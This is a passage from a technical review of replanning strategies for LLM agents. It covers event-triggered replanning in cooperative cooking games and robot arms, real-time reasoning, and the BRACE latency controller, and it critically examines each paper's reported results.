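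Differences in how the two systems make plans may explain some of this. The Crafter agent wrote each plan from scratch, while the PilotRL planner edits its previous plan. The PilotRL planner also chooses among several candidates, which should remove some bad plans. Both features limit the instability that Paglieri and colleagues count as a drawback of planning, but no experiment has tested the two features separately.

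The tasks also differ in how much a new plan can change what the agent is trying to do. A BabyAI agent has one instruction to carry out, so a new plan usually pursues the same goal in a slightly different way. In Crafter, the agent has many goals and may switch between them each time it replans. If this explanation is right, frequent planning should be safest on tasks with a single clear goal, even when the model is weak.

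A plan's level of detail also matters. PilotRL's plans list single moves, which go out of date faster than Crafter's broad intentions, so an interval of five steps is long for a PilotRL plan but short for a Crafter plan. Comparing intervals across studies without accounting for the plans' level of detail can therefore mislead.

How much an agent doesn't know at the start also matters, but it predicts when to replan better than how often. Otani and colleagues' agents knew their tools and worked with stable data, and a single plan was usually enough unless a call failed. On the Six Flags site, the agent learned something decisive when the menu failed. In the red-ball task, the agent had almost nothing left to discover, so updating the plan after every move could only have corrected its own slips. BabyAI tasks with closed doors leave more unseen at the start, so replanning at every step may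 help more there, but Lu and colleagues report only an average over all 400 tasks.

The effect of a mistake on the score should also influence how often an agent should replan. A wrong turn in BabyAI wastes only a few moves, but the judge deducts marks for detours, so acting on an old plan lowers the score even if the agent recovers. Crafter's score counts achievements regardless of the route. This difference in scoring alone would make frequent planning look better in BabyAI than in Crafter.

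On the web, some mistakes are harder to reverse. In *WebRollback*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that agents that only move forward may struggle to recover from a wrong state, and propose giving them an explicit way to go back. That would make an outdated plan less harmful, and so reduce the need to replan before every click. Without it, an agent has good reason to check its plan before submitting a form or making a payment, but little reason to replan before scrolling down a page.

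## Replanning only when something changes: cooperative games and robots

In event-triggered replanning, an agent revises its plan only when a defined signal appears. Otani and colleagues' planner used failed tool calls as its signal, and the trained Crafter model learned when to write a new plan. In a shared kitchen or on a robot, a plan can go wrong before any action fails, because a partner takes over a job or an object slips. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026) built an agent that interrupts its work only when its partner does something unexpected. In one setting of a cooking game, it earned about as much as agents that interrupted their work 20 to 85 times as often.

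### When the world doesn't wait

Crafter and BabyAI pause while the model thinks, but a robot's surroundings keep changing, so a plan can be out of date before the model has finished writing it. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, using three games that move on after the model has written a set number of tokens, whether or not it has chosen an action. An agent that reasoned at length and then carried out several moves scored 0.92 out of 1 at the slowest speed, 32,000 tokens per game step, and 0.05 at the fastest, 4,000 tokens. In one game of Snake, the snake kept moving while the agent planned from its old position, and the finished plan led it into a wall.

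A second design ran two models in parallel. The slow model planned, and the fast one chose each move using the latest state of the game and the slow model's unfinished reasoning. This design's score fell only from 0.90 to 0.58.

Training at real-time speed also helps. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to play Snake and the road-crossing game Frogger. A version trained only on games that paused while it reasoned lost at least 97% of its reward at the highest speed. When Snake moved every 200 tokens, real-time training raised the score from 0.16 to 0.56, and adding new observations to the model's input while it was reasoning raised it further to 0.94. When the game moved every 50 tokens, the new observations added only 0.05, perhaps because the model had little time to use them.

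An early driving study left the model's response time out of its main test. In *PlanAgent*, Zheng, Xing and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4V adjust a simple driving program in a simulator every one, two or three seconds. On difficult traffic scenes, these intervals scored 71.85, 72.51 and 71.35 out of 100 respectively, differences that may be due to chance. But each call to GPT-4V took about 5.6 seconds, longer than any of the intervals, so the simulator must have waited for the model. A real car moving at 10 meters per second would travel 56 meters before the new plan arrived. Zheng and colleagues also criticized their own use of fixed intervals, because ordinary driving software can handle many traffic scenes without a language model.

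### Keeping track of a partner

Goel and colleagues used a version of the cooking game Overcooked in which two players share a kitchen and make burritos from rice, a tortilla, and either steak or mushrooms. Each player can hold one object at a time, and the players can't talk to each other. The agent's partners were 12 programs that the researchers had trained to have different preferences about jobs such as washing plates or fetching ingredients.

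In the agent, called BayesBeliefAgent, a language model chooses a skill, such as washing a plate, and ordinary software carries it out move by move. Meanwhile, a separate program without a language model estimates which of six jobs the partner is doing. The jobs are preparing meat or mushrooms, preparing rice, handling plates, assembling burritos, serving them, and passing items. The program uses Bayes' rule:

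b_new(ψ) = η · b_old(ψ) · ∏ π(aₗ | τₗ, ψ)

Here ψ is a possible job, b(ψ) is the probability that the partner is doing it, and aₗ is one of the partner's recent actions. The history up to that action is τₗ, and η makes the probabilities add up to 1. The agent can't inspect the partner's program, so it uses its own controller to calculate π, the probability that it would take the same action if it were doing that job. The starting probabilities depend on which jobs the partner has already completed in this game.

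Before each update, the agent checks how well its old estimate explains the partner's behavior. It interrupts its current skill only if all of these conditions hold:

- The partner's recent actions had a probability below 0.04 under the job the agent considered most likely.
- That job had been the top estimate for at least three updates.
- The agent had given that job a probability of at least 0.65.
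- The agent is partway through a skill, and a cooldown of six steps since its last interruption has ended.

Suppose the agent gives rice a probability of 80% and plates 10%, and divides the other 10% among the remaining four jobs. It is on its way to wash a plate when the partner picks up a dirty one. Say this action has a probability of 0.5 for a player who is handling plates and 0.02 for a player doing any other job. (These numbers are invented for illustration.) Since 0.02 is below 0.04 and the other conditions hold, the agent stops. It then updates its beliefs:

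- **Rice:** 0.80 × 0.02 = 0.016
- **Plates:** 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.050
- **The other four jobs together:** 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.002

Dividing by the total, 0.068, gives a probability of about 74% for plates and about 24% for rice. The language model receives these probabilities along with the state of the kitchen and can choose a more useful job, such as preparing the steak.

Knowing what the partner was doing was not enough without interrupting the current skill. In the Open kitchen, one of three layouts, BayesBeliefAgent identified the partner's job correctly 79% of the time, and ProAgent, an existing agent that normally finishes its current skill before choosing another, did so 78% of the time. But when ProAgent identified the job correctly, it still chose or continued one that didn't complement it 41% of the time, compared with 20% for BayesBeliefAgent.

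### Similar rewards with fewer interruptions

The researchers compared four triggers, using the same planner and the same information about the partner. One was the contradiction trigger. Another prompted a replan every ten steps, and a third whenever the partner completed a skill or held a relevant item. The last used a second language model to judge when to replan. The table gives the average reward, with the number of replans per game in brackets.

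| Kitchen and partner's specialty | Contradiction | Every 10 steps | Completion or held item | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, plates | 1,533 (2.0) | 1,490 (43) | 1,510 (169) | 1,480 (119) |
| Open, cooking | 337 (1.8) | 515 (15) | 304 (50) | 403 (34) |
| Open, ingredients | 1,420 (3.0) | 1,395 (51) | 1,370 (115) | 1,400 (98) |
| Ring, plates | 663 (1.6) | 695 (67) | 629 (107) | 721 (97) |
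| Ring, cooking | 231 (7.5) | 218 (76) | 202 (88) | 201 (111) |
| Ring, ingredients | 506 (9.3) | 416 (53) | 455 (111) | 558 (103) |

In the third kitchen, Forced Coordination, every trigger failed almost completely, with average rewards between 7 and 19.

These results show a reduction in interruptions but not an increase in reward. In the first row, the reward for the contradiction trigger has a standard deviation of 410. If that describes single games and the other triggers vary as much, the difference between two 20-game averages has a standard error of about 130, far more than the 53-point gap between the best and worst triggers. The clearest difference in reward favors fixed intervals, which led by 178 points, or roughly two standard errors, with cooking partners in the Open kitchen.

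Interrupting does seem better than never interrupting in some settings. In the first row, BayesBeliefAgent earned 343 more points (95% confidence interval 75 to 601) than a version that had the same beliefs in its prompt but always finished the current skill. In the third row, it earned 310 more (42 to 566). The interval included zero in the other five comparisons.

The number of replans also makes the saving in language-model calls look larger than it is. The agent calls its language model whenever a skill ends, and Goel and colleagues list a time limit of 30 steps per skill. A game lasts 2,400 steps, so the agent needs at least about 80 calls even if nothing interrupts it. The "2.0 replans" must therefore count only interruptions. The count of 43 for fixed intervals is also puzzling, since replanning every ten steps should give about 240 replans per game. The contradiction trigger probably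 saves calls, but we can't tell how many from the table.

The planner limits performance more than the choice of trigger does. In the Ring kitchen, TALENTS, an agent trained for this game with reinforcement learning, earned 1.5 to 4 times as much reward as BayesBeliefAgent. Replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.2 raised rewards in some settings and lowered them in others.

### Progress signals for a robot arm

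A robot can use its own progress to decide when to replan. In *Towards Long-horizon Embodied Agents with Tool-Aligned Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) had one model plan the task and another carry out each short step, such as grasping a pot. The second model, a vision-language-action model (VLA), turns camera images and an instruction into arm movements. It also estimates its progress on the current step from 0 to 1. A monitor moves on to the next step when the estimate passes a threshold (0.90 in the paper's example) and calls the planner when progress stalls.

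In one task, the robot dropped a coffee pot. An ordinary VLA continued as though it were still holding the pot, and failed. With the progress signal, the planner detected the failed grasp, withdrew the arm, and retried.

The researchers counted planner calls, excluding the one that writes the first plan, on LIBERO-Long, a set of ten simulated household tasks. They compared the progress signal with a planner that checked the scene every five steps.

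| VLA | Calls per episode, regular checks | Calls per episode, progress signal | Episodes with replanning | Success in those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 109.5 | 1.99 | 40.8% | 47.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 58.2 | 0.30 | 12.2% | 34.4% |
| π0.5 | 57.2 | 0.23 | 11.4% | 61.4% |

The reduction in calls is enormous, but any rare signal would produce one. Showing that it doesn't reduce performance would require testing the same VLAs with regular checks, and Lei and colleagues don't report that comparison. Their closest baseline, a planner that gives instructions at regular intervals, succeeded in 77.0%, 80.2% and 80.4% of episodes with the three VLAs. The full system reached 82.4%, 95.6% and 97.2%, but its VLAs had extra training in following short instructions.

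That training explains most of the gain. With the training but no planner, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 94.8% of episodes and π0.5 in 96.0%. Adding the planner and progress signals raised these rates by 0.8 and 1.2 percentage points, or four and six more successes in 500 episodes, which could be due to chance.

The success rates after replanning are also hard to interpret. Some of those episodes might have succeeded without a new plan, since a VLA can sometimes recover from a missed grasp. The figures also don't match the main results. If 40.8% of OpenVLA's episodes involved replanning and 47.1% of those succeeded, at least 21.6% of all episodes failed, but the failure rate in the main results is only 17.6%. The other two VLAs show the same mismatch, so the two sets of figures probably come from different runs.

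On a real robot arm, the full system succeeded in 35 of 60 trials, compared with 10 for a VLA on its own. This is good evidence for the whole system, but the baseline had no planner, so the comparison doesn't test the trigger.

### BRACE: a budget for each new plan

Replanning also gets slower as the record of a task grows. In a navigation test in *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (Liu, You and colleagues, 2026), a new plan took 2.3 seconds with one agent and a record of about 2,800 tokens, and 29.7 seconds with eight agents and 38,900 tokens.

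Their controller, BRACE, first decides whether to allow a new plan:

u = 1 if τ = 1, Δ ≥ δ and κ ≥ ω; otherwise u = 0

Here τ is 1 when a trigger occurs, such as a failed action, a safety warning or a timer. Δ is the number of steps since the last planner call, and κ is the number since the plan last changed. The thresholds δ and ω are the minimum waits. If δ is 3 and ω is 2, a trigger one step after a new plan has no effect, but a trigger three steps after it can start another plan. Repeated failures can override the waits.

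If BRACE allows a new plan, it limits the planner's input and sets a deadline for the whole call. A component called E-RECAP then shortens the record. It scores each token's likely usefulness and drops the lowest-scoring ones, but always keeps the beginning, which describes the task, and the most recent events. In the eight-agent navigation test, E-RECAP cut planning time from 29.7 to 11.2 seconds, while success fell only from 80% to 79%. Deleting the same number of tokens at random lowered success to 65%.

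The main tests covered three simulators. The slow-call times are 95th percentiles, so 5% of calls took longer.

| Test | Deadline | Missed without BRACE | Missed with BRACE | Slow calls without | Slow calls with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation (Habitat) | 2.5 s | 85.5% | 4.7% | 2.68 s | 2.50 s |
| Passing a shoe between robots (RoboFactory) | 0.25 s | 100% | 50% | 1.60 s | 1.21 s |
| Eight vehicles at an intersection (AirSim) | 2.5 s | 100% | 4.7% | 8.52 s | 1.64 s |

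Every run in these tests succeeded, with or without BRACE. Agents could miss every deadline and still succeed, so lateness evidently had little effect on the outcome. The navigation result also depends heavily on where the deadline was set. Slow calls became only about 0.18 seconds faster, but that brought most of them under the 2.5-second deadline.

In navigation, the whole improvement came from shortening the record. BRACE without shortening missed 85.3% of deadlines, while shortening without BRACE missed 3.6%. Keeping only the most recent 20 tokens missed none. In the shoe task, by contrast, BRACE without shortening halved the missed deadlines, while shortening without BRACE left them at 100%.

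A harder version of the shoe task provides stronger evidence about success. Agents with no replanning, a fixed plan, or ordinary replanning all scored 0%, while BRACE with E-RECAP reached 80%. It replanned slightly more often than the ordinary agent, 36.8 times per episode instead of 30.4, so its advantage can't come from replanning less. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the controller and how much from the shorter input. In another RoboFactory test, shortening alone raised success from 47.6% to 100%, while adding only 28 tokens of retrieved text without shortening lowered success to zero. These figures should be treated with caution, because a rate of 47.6% is impossible with the ten episodes the paper lists.

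On a real robot arm, BRACE succeeded in 18 of 50 attempts at picking up fruit and pushing an object into place, compared with 9 for ordinary replanning and 2 for a single plan. Here it replanned less, about twice per attempt instead of 3.6 times. Its lead over ordinary replanning is about two standard errors. Even with BRACE, the slowest plans took more than 20 seconds.

### When the trigger misses a change

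A trigger saves computation only by ignoring most events, so it may also ignore an important one. BayesBeliefAgent's conditions make this likely when a partner changes jobs gradually. A few ambiguous actions could lower the agent's confidence in the old job from 80% to 60%. A clear contradiction would then not trigger replanning, because confidence has to be at least 65%. The agent would continue its current skill until the skill finished or reached the time limit.

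That limit keeps a missed change from doing damage indefinitely. As a rough illustration, suppose an agent replans at least every 30 steps, and its trigger immediately detects a fraction q of the changes that matter. The agent responds to a missed change after about 15 steps on average, so the average delay across all changes is about 15(1 − q) steps. Replanning every 10 steps gives an average delay of about 5 steps. The trigger therefore responds faster on average only if it detects more than two-thirds of the changes, though it may still be worth using below that level if planner calls are expensive.

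The robot's progress signal can also fail because it is trained to track how much of a recorded movement has passed, not whether the object is where it should be. An arm might go through the motions of a grasp and report progress with nothing in its gripper. In one memory test, some steps ended before the robot had achieved their physical goals. The planner detected this and repeated the failed step, which it could do only because it also checked the scene.

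Detecting a problem late can be almost as bad as not detecting it at all. Liu and colleagues tested this in a simplified environment where agents can become deadlocked. Agents succeeded in 98.3% of episodes when the controller judged deadlocks from one step of evidence, 25.0% when it used three steps, and 6.7% when it used five. Slower detection also led to more replanning, with planner calls rising from 14 to 160 per episode.

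The best result in that experiment came with both minimum waits set to zero. Adding a three-step wait between planner calls lowered success to 81.7%, and requiring agents to keep each plan for two steps lowered it to 75.0%. Waiting periods may prevent needless replanning, but they can also delay a necessary change of plan. At the AirSim intersection, near-misses rose from 24.7 to 29.2 per episode with BRACE, although there were no collisions. The increase may be due to chance, since there were only ten episodes, but it is a reason to measure safety as well as speed.

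Agents may fail to adapt even when they are told about a change. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six models on web tasks in which the user added to, revised or withdrew a request partway through. The agents often continued with outdated assumptions or gave answers that didn't fit the new request. The user had stated each change outright, so a more sensitive replanning trigger would not have fixed these failures.
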